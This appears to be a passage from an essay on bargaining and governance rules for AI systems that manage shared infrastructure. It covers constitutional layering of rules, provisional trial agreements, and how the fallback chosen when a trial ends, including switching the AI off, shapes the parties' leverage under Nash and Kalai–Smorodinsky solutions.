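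Designers can also make the bargaining rule harder to change than the decisions it governs. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that run buildings. Ordinary votes could change tariffs and comfort settings but not the higher rules. Gafni doubts that this separation holds, because a majority that controls budgets, appointments and emergencies can make the higher rule meaningless. On the grid, a majority that decided which policies the verifier examines could use decoys to move the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome without changing the rule.

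Parties who can't commit to a rule for ten years may still accept one for a few months. They should record what they failed to agree on, so that they can start with those points when they review the rule. *Living constitutions* (2026) suggests a similar process for the documents that guide AI models, with each provision marked as settled, contested or underdetermined, though the process has been tested only in simulations so far.

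The most important term of a trial is what happens if the parties can't agree when it ends. Suppose they try Nash's rule. If the rule stays in force until both agree to replace it, the next talks start from (6, 3.5), which is already on the frontier. The hospital or the river authority can then block any change, and the trial becomes permanent unless the verifier certifies something better for both. If the AI is switched off instead, the talks start again from (0, 0), and each party can threaten the other with a summer without the AI. A default of an even chance of P or R lies between these. Both parties would still have a reason to reach a new agreement, but if they failed, each would lose 1 point compared with Q rather than everything the AI has given them.
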